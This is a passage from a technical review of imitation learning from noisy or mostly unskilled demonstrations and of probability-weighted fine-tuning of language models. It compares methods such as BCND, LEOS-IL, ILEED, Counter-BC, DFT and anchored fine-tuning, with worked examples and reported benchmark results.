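A network may also learn a shortcut more easily than a response that depends on details of the state. With live weights, this could give the shortcut an early advantage even where it is not the most frequent behavior. *PriFT* tracked token probabilities during language-model fine-tuning and found that live weights turned the model's early preferences into near certainty, while ordinary fine-tuning changed the probabilities less sharply.

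In states that only experts reach, all the data are skilled, but the policy first has to get there. If the experts, 30 percent of all drivers, take a mountain road and everyone else takes the main road, sharpening at the fork leads the policy away from the mountain road, and it never uses what it has learned about driving there. Likewise, a wrong mode does no harm in states that the policy never reaches.

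Even a policy that takes the mountain road may drive badly on it, for the same reason that BCND may neglect a robot's grasp. If 2 percent of the data come from that road, and the first policy gives the recorded actions an average likelihood of 0.1 there and 0.8 elsewhere, the road receives only about 0.25 percent of the total weight in the next round.

### Exchanging "expert" and "non-expert"

Without further information, no algorithm can distinguish a common skill from a common mistake. The traffic engineer who sided with the seven late brakers changed which policy was good without changing the data. Skilled and unskilled can be swapped this way in any mixture of two policies, say π₁ with a share of 70 percent and π₂ with 30 percent. A learner without labels must treat the recordings the same way whether π₁ or π₂ is the skilled one. Practice in a simulator does not help unless the simulator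 provides a reward, because the physics is also the same in both cases.

The loss can be calculated for a single state in which π₁ always takes action 1, π₂ always takes action 2, and only the skilled action earns a reward of 1. A policy that takes action 1 with probability q has an expected reward of q if π₁ is skilled and 1 − q if π₂ is skilled. The lower of these two rewards is at most one half for any algorithm. Full self-weighting earns 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

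The theorem in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* also holds if the labels "expert" and "non-expert" are swapped, which is why RIL-Co's reward reverses when experts are the minority. NAILGUN has the same weakness. Suppose corruption replaces 60 percent of the expert's answers with one particular mistake. With ρ = 1, the condition (1 + ρ)α′ < 1 fails because 2 × 0.6 is 1.2. But a user who believed the mistake was the skilled action would put the corruption rate at 40 percent, and the condition would appear to hold because 2 × 0.4 is 0.8. The algorithm would then converge on the mistake, and the user could not detect this from the answers.

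Sriraman and colleagues show that the same answers can come from a reliable expert whose answers were heavily corrupted or from a less reliable expert whose answers were corrupted less. Suppose 60 percent of answers are "brake early" and 40 percent are "brake late". The expert might always brake early, with corruption changing 40 percent of the answers. Or the expert might brake early only 75 percent of the time, with corruption replacing 20 percent of the answers with "brake late". To rule out such alternatives, Sriraman and colleagues assume that the expert is deterministic and that corruption is limited.

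A similar problem arises for methods that infer people's goals from their behavior. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behavior alone does not determine both what people want and how well they pursue it. A driver who always brakes late might be skillfully saving time or clumsily trying to give passengers a smooth ride. Neither watching the driver in more environments nor preferring simple explanations settles the question. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs some normative assumptions, which observation cannot supply.

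### Returning several candidates

A learner that cannot tell from the data which behavior is skilled can still narrow down the possibilities. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, study datasets in which a fraction α of the points is good and the rest are arbitrary, possibly chosen by an adversary. For α = 1/2, they make the exchange argument that no method can tell the good data from the bad if one is a shifted copy of the other. They therefore let the algorithm return several answers, and call a problem (m, ε) list-decodably solvable if an efficient algorithm can return at most m answers, at least one of which is within ε of the truth.

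The list can be short because a dataset has room for only 1/α separate groups that each contain a fraction α of the points. Bad points close to the good ones can't move the estimate far, and bad points far away form their own cluster. For estimating an average, Charikar and colleagues obtain an error on the order of σ, the spread of the good data, when good data are a clear majority. When good data are half or less, the best answer on the list has an error of about σ/√α, ignoring logarithmic factors. If a quarter of the data are good, that is about 2σ.

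Charikar and colleagues estimate informally that about log m verified examples are enough to choose from a list of m candidates. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that the choice can be only as accurate as the list, and studies how to make the list more accurate. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) applies the idea of verified examples to labels from crowd workers, and shows that a learner can still find a good threshold rule when most of the workers are adversarial.

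These theorems concern problems such as estimating averages and minimizing convex losses, so they do not directly cover neural-network policies. The approach would still suit some cases where self-weighting fails. For example, a list would contain all three good actions and the mediocre one, whereas repeated weighting keeps only the mediocre one.

For a task with many states, the candidates would have to be whole policies, because two options in each of 20 states give more than a million combinations. Starting self-weighting from several different policies might produce these candidates, since a policy with a single bell curve tends to settle on a nearby peak. If experts gave 30 percent of the demonstrations, at most three groups, including the experts, could be that large, and a few demonstrations known to be skilled could be enough to choose among them.

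## Tests on data where mediocre behavior is common

Pan and colleagues compared six imitation methods on data in which at most half of the examples were skilled. All the mistakes came from one mediocre policy, so they were consistent with one another, which makes them much harder for self-weighting to handle than random errors.

### Half or a tenth expert data

Pan and colleagues trained a policy by reinforcement learning on four simulated MuJoCo tasks. The final checkpoint served as the expert and an early one as the unskilled policy. Six simulated demonstrators each supplied 5,000 state-action pairs, drawn from the two checkpoints in different proportions. In one test, the expert's share ranged from 10 to 90 percent across demonstrators and averaged 50 percent. In the other, it ranged from 5 to 15 percent and averaged 10 percent.

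The table gives average returns at the end of training. Pan and colleagues propose LEOS-IL. ILEED comes from *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022). Both methods require each example to be labeled with who produced it.

| Task, expert share | Unskilled policy | BC | ILEED | GAIL | RIL-Co | Weighted GAIL | LEOS-IL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
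| Ant, 50% | 1,266 | 1,342 | 1,428 | 1,387 | 102 | 1,744 | 6,085 |
| HalfCheetah, 50% | 4,030 | 2,318 | 1,526 | 3,036 | 1,632 | 4,336 | 8,751 |
| Swimmer, 50% | 42 | 21 | 17 | 77 | 29 | 116 | 305 |
| Walker2d, 50% | 554 | 308 | 440 | 949 | 1,187 | 665 | 3,959 |
| Ant, 10% | 1,266 | 1,473 | 1,377 | 1,440 | 2 | 972 | 5,932 |
| HalfCheetah, 10% | 4,030 | 3,754 | 3,768 | 3,163 | 964 | 3,976 | 7,335 |
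| Swimmer, 10% | 42 | 28 | 34 | 37 | 45 | 49 | 195 |
| Walker2d, 10% | 554 | 437 | 605 | 738 | 1,140 | 704 | 2,962 |

LEOS-IL had the highest return in every row. When half the data came from the expert, it also beat a version of GAIL trained only on the expert pairs, except on HalfCheetah. When only a tenth did, that version of GAIL beat LEOS-IL on every task except Ant. LEOS-IL still fell well short of the expert on some tasks, such as HalfCheetah, where the expert's return was 15,948.

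Weighted GAIL came second in five of the eight rows. RIL-Co came second in both tests on Walker2d, with returns well above those of BC. Plain BC came second on Ant when a tenth of the data was expert.

BC did better on all four tasks when a smaller share of the data came from experts. On HalfCheetah, its return rose from 2,318 when half the data was expert data to 3,754 when a tenth was, close to the unskilled policy's 4,030. This is likely because a policy fitted to an even mixture of two ways of running ends up between them and runs worse than either. When nine in ten examples come from the unskilled policy, BC can at least copy that policy consistently.

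RIL-Co did worse on Ant than its theory predicts. Without an expert majority, the learner should at worst copy the unskilled policy, but RIL-Co scored far below that policy in both tests, so it copied neither the unskilled policy nor the expert. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an expert majority and the accumulation of wrong pseudo-labels. Shorter training may also have contributed, since the learners trained for about 3 million steps, compared with 20 million in RIL-Co's original tests.

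Pan and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves but did not test BCND. They used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm for every method that trains in the simulator. The reported returns depend on when training stops. On Swimmer with half expert data, the best BC checkpoint had a return of 329, more than LEOS-IL's final 305, but BC's last five checkpoints averaged only 21. In the label-free setting, a user has no reward to use in choosing the best checkpoint.

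### Demonstrator identity and one expert answer

LEOS-IL can work with a minority of experts because it compares people instead of counting actions. It trains a scoring model f(s, a), which estimates the probability that a pair came from the expert policy, as follows:

1. Guess each demonstrator's expert share α_i at random.
2. Train f by using it to predict which demonstrator produced each pair.
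3. Set each α_i to the fraction of that demonstrator's pairs for which f exceeds 0.5, and repeat from step 2.
4. If the estimated shares come out nearly equal, start again with new guesses.
5. Ask an expert about a few pairs. If the answers mostly contradict the scores, replace f with 1 − f and each α_i with 1 − α_i.

When everyone supplies the same amount of data, the model takes the probability that demonstrator i produced a pair to be proportional to

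(α_i − ½) f + ½ (1 − α_i).

This is α_i/2 for a pair that is certainly expert (f = 1) and (1 − α_i)/2 for one that is certainly unskilled (f = 0). In the first test, an expert pair was therefore nine times as likely to come from the best demonstrator as from the worst. Adding many equally poor demonstrators to the dataset would make expert behavior rarer but would not change this ratio.

The comparison is less informative when the demonstrators are similar. In the second test, an expert pair was only three times as likely to come from the best demonstrator as from the worst, and an unskilled pair was almost equally likely to come from any of the six. On Walker2d, only 43 percent of the pairs the model labeled expert were labeled correctly.

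LEOS-IL therefore keeps updating the scoring model while the learner trains in the simulator, with −log(1 − f) as the reward. The model learns to give the learner's behavior low scores, and the method repeatedly reselects the highest-scoring demonstrations as examples of expert behavior. By the end, 92 percent of the selected pairs on Walker2d were expert. On Ant, where a tenth of the data was expert, removing the reselection cut the return from 5,932 to 3,316.

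The expert query is necessary because training can produce an inverted scoring model. Replacing f with 1 − f and every α_i with 1 − α_i does not change the formula's value. For example, f = 0.8 with α_i = 0.9 gives 0.37, and so does f = 0.2 with α_i = 0.1. We can therefore use demonstrator identity to separate the two behaviors, but not to tell which one is skilled.

Pan and colleagues used five queries in their main tests. With one query instead of five, the return on Ant fell from 6,085 to 5,434 when half the data was expert, and from 5,932 to 5,810 when a tenth was. A single answer about a randomly chosen pair is misleading whenever the model has misclassified that pair. This would happen less than 0.1 percent of the time on Ant with half expert data, but 14 percent of the time on Walker2d with a tenth. Taking the majority of five answers would lower the 14 percent to about 2 percent.

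LEOS-IL also received a third piece of information in these tests, the true share of expert demonstrations, which a user would not normally know. Pan and colleagues used it to set the fraction of demonstrations that the method selects as expert. When a tenth of the Ant data was expert, selecting 20 percent reduced the return to 1,757, while selecting 5 percent left it almost unchanged at 5,888, so a user who has to guess the fraction is safer guessing low.

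The method assumes that all demonstrators mix the same two behaviors in different proportions, which was true of this data because it was constructed that way. Real people also differ in style. If one operator always approaches an object from the left and another from the right, a model trained to tell them apart may learn the side of approach instead of skill. A few expert answers could reverse the model's score, but it still would not measure skill.

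ILEED also uses demonstrator identity, but it needs no expert query and no practice in the environment. With K possible actions, it models demonstrator i as following

ρ_i(s) π(a|s) + (1 − ρ_i(s)) / K,

where π is the skilled policy and ρ_i(s) is the demonstrator's expertise in state s. With four actions and an expertise of 0.6, a demonstrator takes the skilled action 70 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. ILEED then finds the policy and the expertise levels that together make the recordings most likely.

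This model treats all mistakes as random. Beliaev and colleagues tested it on a grid world with moving obstacles, where one of ten demonstrators was competent and the other nine acted almost entirely at random. ILEED scored 0.91 and BC scored 0.18, though BC scored only 0.63 even when all ten demonstrators were competent. In Pan and colleagues' tests with the same one-tenth share of expert data, ILEED did about as well as BC on Ant and HalfCheetah and far worse than LEOS-IL on every task. The kind of mistake probably explains most of the difference between the two sets of results. The skilled action is still the most common one when nine demonstrators act at random, but it may not be when all the mistakes come from the same policy.

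Shared mistakes can also make ILEED rank people in the wrong order. Suppose braking early is correct, but four of six drivers always brake late and the other two always brake early. The recordings are more likely under the model if late braking is the skilled action, because it then predicts four drivers perfectly and has to treat only two, rather than four, as acting at random. ILEED therefore rates the late brakers as the experts.

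### Independent results for BCND

Several groups have tested BCND against their own methods. Xu and colleagues usually found it worse than BC when most of the data was poor. In *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning*, Sun, He and colleagues (2023) tested it on nine simulated movement tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and nine robot manipulation tasks from CausalWorld. Chen and colleagues tested it on expert recordings of four tasks, to which they added artificial noise.

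The table compares BCND with plain cloning. The first two rows use a single BC policy for plain cloning and average the returns over nine tasks. The other rows use an average of five BC policies.

| Data | Kind of bad data | BCND | Plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control | About 80% of episodes below expert level | 195 | 129 |
| CausalWorld | Test conditions differ from the recorded ones | 245 | 401 |
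| FetchPick | Gaussian noise on 20% of states and 20% of actions | 53% | 51% |
| FetchPush | Same | 71% | 72% |
| HandRotate | Gaussian noise on 40% of states and 40% of actions | 55% | 51% |
| Walker | Gaussian noise on 20% of states and 20% of actions | 5,145 | 5,171 |

On the DeepMind Control tasks, Sun and colleagues counted only the top 20 percent of episodes by reward as expert, and BCND still beat BC on eight of the nine tasks. This is consistent with the mode condition if the weaker episodes contained different mistakes from one another or were right in most states, but Sun and colleagues do not report how often each action occurred. Part of the gain may come from BCND's ensemble, since the BC baseline was a single policy. In Sasaki and Yamashina's ablation, averaging five policies without weights more than doubled the score. BCND and BC both scored poorly on the DeepMind Control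 tasks, where the highest possible return is 1,000.

BCND did worse than BC on seven of the nine CausalWorld tasks. On the tower-building task, it scored 139 and BC scored 785. Sun and colleagues suggest that recordings made under one set of conditions amount to low-quality data for another. If so, the most common recorded action may be wrong under the new conditions, and weighting makes the policy less likely to take any other action.

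In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the skilled action was clearly the mode, because most actions were clean and the noise was centered on the correct value. Yet BCND did only slightly better than the plain ensemble on FetchPick and HandRotate, and slightly worse on the other two tasks. There are two likely reasons:

- Noise centered on the skilled action hardly shifts the average, so plain BC already aims at roughly the right place and the weights have little to correct.
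- Much of the noise was in the states. A weight based on the action's likelihood cannot restore a wrongly recorded state, and it may reject a correct action because it looks wrong for the corrupted state.

The method that Chen and colleagues propose, which also repairs states, reached 92 percent on FetchPick with five policies.

BCND should have a larger advantage when the errors all point in one direction. Chen and colleagues created such errors on FetchPick by adding a constant offset to the noise, which still affected 20 percent of the recorded values. Success with BC fell from 44 to 9 percent under Gaussian noise and from 75 percent to zero under uniform noise. Clean actions were still the most common, so this would have been a good test of self-weighting, but they did not run BCND on it.

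Sagheb and Losey varied the form of the noise more directly. When their simulated demonstrator acted correctly except for occasional random errors, BCND was sometimes the best of five methods. It was less competitive when the demonstrator made a small error in every action. If those errors are uniform, every action within a certain distance of the correct one is equally common, so the data have no clear mode for the weights to emphasize.

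### Imitating a nearby action

Sagheb and Losey's Counterfactual Behavior Cloning (Counter-BC) is meant for small errors of this kind. It assumes that the intended action lies within a distance Δ of the recorded one. The policy may then imitate any action in that range, including one that nobody demonstrated.

Let Z be the probability that the policy gives to the whole range around a recorded action, and let π̂ be the policy restricted to that range and rescaled to add up to 1. The loss for that recording is

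−Σ π̂(a′|s) log π(a′|s) = H(π̂) − log Z,

where the sum covers the actions a′ in the range and H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The first term falls when the policy commits to one action, and the second falls when the policy puts more of its probability inside the range. The weight π̂ is a live self-weight, but it covers nearby actions instead of only the recorded one. With Δ = 0 the range contains a single action, π̂ is always 1, and the method becomes plain BC.

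Suppose three drivers in the same state press the brake pedal at 42, 50 and 58 percent, and Δ is 10. Their ranges, 32–52, 40–60 and 48–68, all contain 50. If pressures come in whole percentages, a policy that always presses at 50 has zero loss on all three recordings. BC would spread its probability over the three pressures. Neighboring states also influence the choice, because a network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs.

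If a mistake is far from the correct action, with 60 percent of presses at 50 and 40 percent at 10, the two ranges do not overlap, and a flexible policy minimizes the loss by giving them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Counter-BC then does not amplify the majority as self-weighting would, but it does not remove the mistake either. Increasing Δ to 20 makes this worse, because both ranges then contain 30, and always pressing at 30 has zero loss even though nobody did it. A bias shared by all the drivers would also remain. If everyone presses too softly, the ranges may include the right pressure, but the loss does not favor it over an even softer one.

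The size of Δ is thus an outside assumption about how large the mistakes are, much as BCND relies on an assumption about how common they are. Sagheb and Losey recommend scaling the actions to a unit sphere and setting Δ between 0.2 for good demonstrators and 0.5 for inexperienced ones. They found that too large a value can make the policy worse than BC. They say the method suits demonstrators who share a goal, even if their skill differs.

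The main test of Counter-BC with people used a real robot arm. Twenty participants practiced with a joystick for two to five minutes, then each recorded two minutes of air hockey. Policies trained on samples of the pooled data then played autonomously. Across 50 training runs per method, Counter-BC hit the puck significantly more often than BC, BCND or a simplified version of ILEED. The participants sometimes missed the puck or hit it off-center, and a method that smooths out small errors should help with this.

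### Human operators

Several methods can be compared on robomimic's multi-operator data, which contains 50 demonstrations per task from each of six people, two in each of the groups Better, Okay and Worse. On the task of moving a can into a bin, Sagheb and Losey report that Counter-BC's success rate was, in relative terms, 21 percent higher than BC's and 11 percent higher than BCND's. BCND's success rate was therefore about 9 percent higher than BC's. Self-weighting seems to help somewhat on this data, but much less than in the best simulated tests.

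On the square-nut task, Beliaev and colleagues compared ILEED with BC-RNN, a form of BC that also uses recent states. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Operators | Demonstrations | BC-RNN | ILEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 100 | 39.3 | 46.7 |
| Okay | 100 | 45.3 | 53.3 |
| Better | 100 | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Worse and Better | 200 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| All | 300 | 78.0 | 78.0 |

Without any weighting, adding the weaker operators' recordings to the Better group's raised BC-RNN's success rate from 66 to 78 percent. The larger quantity of data probably explains much of this gain. But if the weaker operators had all shared a habit that made the task fail, their 200 recordings should have outweighed the 100 good ones and lowered the success rate. The score counts only whether the policy completes the task, so the weaker operators may still share habits that waste time. ILEED's advantage disappeared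 when all six operators were included, which suggests that estimating expertise matters less when data are plentiful.

Chess offers more direct evidence about people's mistakes. Beliaev and colleagues divided players of king-and-pawn endgames into five equal groups by rating and used ILEED to estimate each group's expertise without giving it the ratings. From the weakest group to the strongest, the estimates were 0.9207, 0.9274, 0.9298, 0.9328 and 0.9329. The order is correct, although the top two groups are practically tied. If the weaker players had mostly made the same wrong moves, ILEED would have tended to count those moves as skilled and rank the weaker players higher. Agreement with other players therefore seems to go with skill in these endgames, but we cannot assume the same of robot operators.

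*SynIL* (Tanaka, Kutsuzawa and colleagues, 2026) judges skill by coordination between joints rather than by frequency, based on neuroscience research linking such coordination to skilled movement. For each short stretch of a recording, the method measures how well a few fixed patterns of joint movement can describe the whole motion. For example, if a movement has three degrees of freedom, and one pattern accounts for 80 percent of the variation, two for 95 percent and three for all of it, the coordination score is the average, 0.92. A clumsier movement with values of 50, 80 and 100 percent scores 0.77.

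Standing still would look perfectly coordinated, so the full score also rewards the amount of movement. A reward function learned from these scores then guides offline reinforcement learning. Tanaka and colleagues report substantially higher success than BC on the multi-operator robomimic data. The score does not depend on how many people move a certain way, so it could in principle favor a skilled minority. However, it would not detect that a smooth, well-coordinated movement was aimed at the wrong target.

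### Checks before relying on the weights

Before training a final policy with self-weights, a user can test whether the weights track skill. The simplest check is to compare some of the highest- and lowest-weighted examples from similar situations, such as approaches to the same junction. If the situations differ, the comparison may only show that demonstrators agree more in some states than in others.

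A reviewer checking the scores needs to sample both the pairs labeled expert and the pairs labeled unskilled. On Walker2d, with a tenth of the data from the expert, 43 percent of the pairs that LEOS-IL's scoring model first labeled expert came from the expert, compared with 0.15 percent of those it labeled unskilled. A reviewer who looked only at the first group would find mostly unskilled pairs and might conclude that the scores were inverted. Ten random pairs from each group would probably include about four expert pairs from the first and none from the second, which would rule that out. This requires someone who can recognize skill, so the method is no longer strictly label-free, but the check takes minutes, while labeling everything might take weeks.

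Checking the total weight on each phase of the task is also useful, because short but essential phases such as gripping can lose most of their weight. If they do, the user can restore the balance by rescaling the weights within each phase.

If the recordings include names or session numbers, the user can also test for shared habits, for example by training a policy on all operators but one and checking the likelihood it assigns to the left-out operator's obvious mistakes. If the likelihood is high, the other operators make the same mistakes, and self-weighting is likely to reinforce them. Mistakes with a low likelihood are probably individual errors that the weights will suppress. Testing every operator this way takes only one training run per operator.

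Repeating the whole procedure with different random starting parameters can also show whether the weights are amplifying chance. They are if the highest-weighted action in an important state changes from run to run. Even if the runs agree, they may all be making the same mistake.

Finally, the user can run the weighted policy and a plain BC policy on the real task, where possible with the same number of policies in each ensemble. Only this check measures success directly, but it takes more trials than people often expect. If BC succeeds in 10 of 20 trials and the weighted policy in 14 of 20, the difference could easily be due to chance. The same success rates over 100 trials each would be fairly convincing evidence of a real difference.

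## Token weighting in language-model fine-tuning

Self-weighting is also common in language-model training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on prompts paired with good responses, such as math problems with worked solutions. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Generalization of SFT* that ordinary fine-tuning is behavioral cloning in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

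GOLD, an earlier method from Pang and He's *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (2020), treats text generation as offline reinforcement learning. It gives more weight to tokens in the reference text to which the model already assigns high probability, and it outperformed maximum likelihood on summarization, question generation and translation. *MixCE* (2023) combines the usual forward cross-entropy with a reverse cross-entropy term. The reverse term penalizes a model for generating text that is unlikely under the data. The best ratio of the two terms varied between experiments, and the paper offers no rule for choosing it.

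### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu and colleagues brought the plain self-weight into current practice with Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT). For a demonstrated token y in context s, the loss is

−sg[π(y|s)] · log π(y|s),

where sg, for "stop gradient", tells the software to treat the weight as a constant. This is a live weight, so DFT minimizes the symmetric loss 1 − π. Other papers call it the −p loss, with p standing for the model's probability of the demonstrated token.

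The derivation treats fine-tuning as a kind of reinforcement learning in which the model samples its own responses and earns a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly. A demonstration with probability 0.01 would come up once in 100 samples. Ordinary fine-tuning trains on it every time, which is equivalent to counting each success 100 times. In general, each success is weighted by 1/π, where π is the probability the model assigns to the demonstration. Wu and colleagues attribute unstable training and overfitting to this factor, and they cancel it by multiplying the loss by π. They do this token by token, because the probability of a whole response is tiny. Five hundred tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 10^−23.

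The algebra is correct, but it explains less than Wu and colleagues suggest. A factor of 1/π does not by itself make the gradient huge, because the gradient of π shrinks along with π. The log-loss gradient with respect to the demonstrated token's score never exceeds 1. The imagined reward also measures agreement with the demonstration, so a wrong solution in the data gets the same reward as a right one.

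Wu and colleagues trained several open models on 100,000 worked solutions from the NuminaMath-CoT dataset and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems, sampling 16 responses to each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics, had an average accuracy of 15.9 percent before fine-tuning, 18.0 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6 percent after DFT. On the hard problems of OlympiadBench, ordinary fine-tuning lowered its accuracy from 15.9 to 12.6 percent, while DFT raised it to 27.1 percent.

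Part of this gain probably comes from sharpening. Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which favors a model whose training has concentrated its probabilities. Hu and colleagues showed that DFT pushes a model toward the most common token. In their test, they sampled at 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens. The table gives the average percent correct in both tests for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model of the same family.

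| Test | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, temperature 1 | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |
| Hu and colleagues, temperature 0.7 | 33.7 | 33.9 | 35.9 |

The tests also differ in other ways, including the amount of training data (100,000 solutions versus 10,000). But DFT's score hardly changed, while the other two rose by more than 10 points, as we would expect if lowering the temperature has much of the same effect as DFT.

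Concentrating the probabilities can also reduce the number of problems a model solves in repeated attempts. *PriFT* repeated the comparison on the 7B model at temperature 1 and counted the problems that at least one of 16 responses solved. The model solved 64.1 percent of them before fine-tuning, 55.5 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 53.9 percent after DFT, even though DFT made correct answers more frequent.

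### What pretraining adds to the weight

A robot policy trained with BCND starts from random parameters, so its likelihoods come entirely from the demonstrations. A language model's likelihoods also reflect its pretraining. If one worked solution contains "7 × 8 = 54", the model will give 54 a low probability even if no other solution in the dataset multiplies 7 by 8. Weighting by likelihood can then reduce the mistake's influence on fine-tuning.

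Language data rarely provide several actions in the same state. Two responses to the same prompt usually diverge within a few words, after which each context occurs only once. The single recorded token is then the most common one by default, whether it is right or wrong. Since there is seldom a competing token, the weights mostly determine how strongly the model learns the recorded one.

The outside information is only as reliable as the pretraining. A popular misconception can also be common in the pretraining text, in which case the model may give it a high probability. If the text did not cover a subject, we can infer from a low probability only that the token is unfamiliar.

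### Strong, partial and missing prior knowledge

In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li and colleagues tested how much this matters using 8 models and 27 benchmarks. They measured a model's prior knowledge by the average probability it gives to the training tokens before fine-tuning. For mathematics, this average was 0.81 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.76 with LLaMA-3.1-8B. It was about 0.5 for medical reasoning and about 0.01 for puzzles built from words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters.

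The table gives average accuracy in percent. For the puzzles, only an exact match counts.

| Subject | Model | Before fine-tuning | Log loss | −p loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Mathematics | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Medicine | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 35.2 | 0 |
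| Puzzles | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |

The −p loss clearly beats the log loss in mathematics, roughly ties with it in medicine and fails completely on the puzzles. There, the −p loss lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score for how closely an answer's spelling resembles the correct one from 44.9 to 10.2, while the log loss raised it to 82.5.

The model learned so little because the −p loss, like MAE in image classification, has a very small gradient on unlikely labels. At p = 0.01, this gradient is a hundredth of the log loss's. Suppose training adjusted only the demonstrated token's score, in small steps with the same learning rate. Raising the token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 would take about 19 times as many steps with the −p loss as with the log loss. Starting from 0.0001, it would take nearly 1,000 times as many.

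In mathematics, ignoring unlikely tokens helps. Li and colleagues changed the log loss to ignore every token with a probability below 0.2, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 38.2 percent, slightly more than with the −p loss. In a test on the 1.5B model, they ranked the training tokens by the probability the model assigned them before fine-tuning. Most of the damage from the log loss came from the least likely tenth. Training on only the most likely tenth gave the best results with every loss they tried. Fine-tuning here seems to draw out an ability the model already has, a process that unlikely tokens mostly hinder.

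Results in other subjects fit the pattern. The −p loss also did better in programming, and the log loss did better in languages with little training text. In general instruction-following, the −p loss became more competitive as the model grew from 3 to 14 billion parameters. Li and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the average probability of the training tokens before choosing a loss. This check takes little compute, but they warn that a model can be confident and wrong.

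### Longer solutions reverse the result

The complexity of the solutions matters as well as prior knowledge of the subject. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) kept the subject fixed at mathematics and varied the complexity of the solutions. The simple solutions came from NuminaMath and averaged 426 tokens. The medium and complex ones came from another language model, Qwen3-4B, and averaged 1,337 and 9,062 tokens. The complex solutions often change direction, marked by words such as "wait" and "alternatively". The table gives average accuracy in percent.

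| Solutions | Qwen2.5-7B, log loss | Qwen2.5-7B, −p loss | Qwen3-14B-Base, log loss | Qwen3-14B-Base, −p loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 19.9 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 43.0 |
| Medium | 39.2 | 39.6 | 47.5 | 48.4 |
| Complex | 46.4 | 17.0 | 56.1 | 48.0 |

Yu and colleagues argue that the turning points in a long solution are hard to predict and essential to learn, so a loss that gives little weight to unlikely tokens breaks the chain of reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B's response lengths support this. After training on the complex solutions, the model wrote an average of 29,000 tokens with the −p loss and 14,000 with the log loss, so the model trained with the −p loss may never have learned when to stop. Yu and colleagues did not tune the learning rate separately for each loss, which may exaggerate the difference.

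The table also shows that better demonstrations helped Qwen2.5-7B more than better weights did, which puts the original DFT result in context. On the simple solutions, replacing the log loss with the −p loss raised accuracy by 14 points. Keeping the log loss and switching to medium solutions raised it by 19. With the medium solutions, the −p loss lost nearly all of its advantage over the log loss.

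### Anchoring the model to its starting point

A live weight can reinforce itself, because each increase in a token's probability also increases its weight. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that DFT moves a model far from its starting point. They add a penalty to the DFT loss:

λ · KL(π_base ‖ π),

where π_base is a frozen copy of the model before fine-tuning and λ is 0.05. The penalty grows quickly when the new model rules out a token that the old one considered plausible. Suppose the old model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the demonstrations always contain the first. The DFT loss alone would push the first token's probability to 1. The combined loss is lowest at about 0.976, so the alternative survives.

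Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical exam questions. Its average score on three tests was 31.4 percent before training, 33.4 after ordinary fine-tuning, 29.2 after DFT and 42.0 after the anchored version. Adding the same kind of penalty to ordinary fine-tuning gave only 31.0, so the improvement depends on both the weights and the anchor. The differences were smaller with 100,000 questions, where ordinary fine-tuning scored 35.7 percent, DFT 38.1 and the anchored version 40.0.

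The anchor costs little in mathematics. On Qwen2.5-7B with 10,000 examples, DFT scored 27.8 and the anchored version 28.8, against 16.7 for ordinary fine-tuning.

The company Writer has since used the anchored loss on a much larger model. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (Du, Kamble and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning an open model with 744 billion parameters to carry out office tasks with software tools. The resulting model beat Writer's previous default on all six benchmarks, but the two were built on different base models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights.

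### Weights from the untouched model

*PriFT* removes the feedback rather than restraining it, by computing each token's weight with a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning. BCND also uses a frozen copy, but one that has already trained on the demonstrations.

Hu and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a flexible model, the fine-tuned model's action distribution is proportional to p(a|s) · π_0(a|s), where p is again the distribution of actions in the data and π_0 is the starting model. Suppose 60 percent of the demonstrations make the same mistake at some step and 40 percent take the correct one, while the starting model gives the mistake a probability of 0.1 and the correct step 0.6. The products are 0.06 and 0.24, so the fine-tuned model takes the correct step 80 percent of the time. The starting model favors the correct step strongly enough to outweigh the majority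 of demonstrations. With live weights, the first full update gives the same 80 percent, but the starting model's influence fades with each further update, and the mistake becomes more likely than the correct step at the fifth.

*PriFT* tested whether the copy can be fine-tuned before it supplies the weights. Training the copy with DFT on as few as 2,000 medical questions made the final model substantially worse, and with enough training of the copy, the results fell below those of live weights. Freezing the weights is therefore not enough if the copy has already picked up the biases of fine-tuning.

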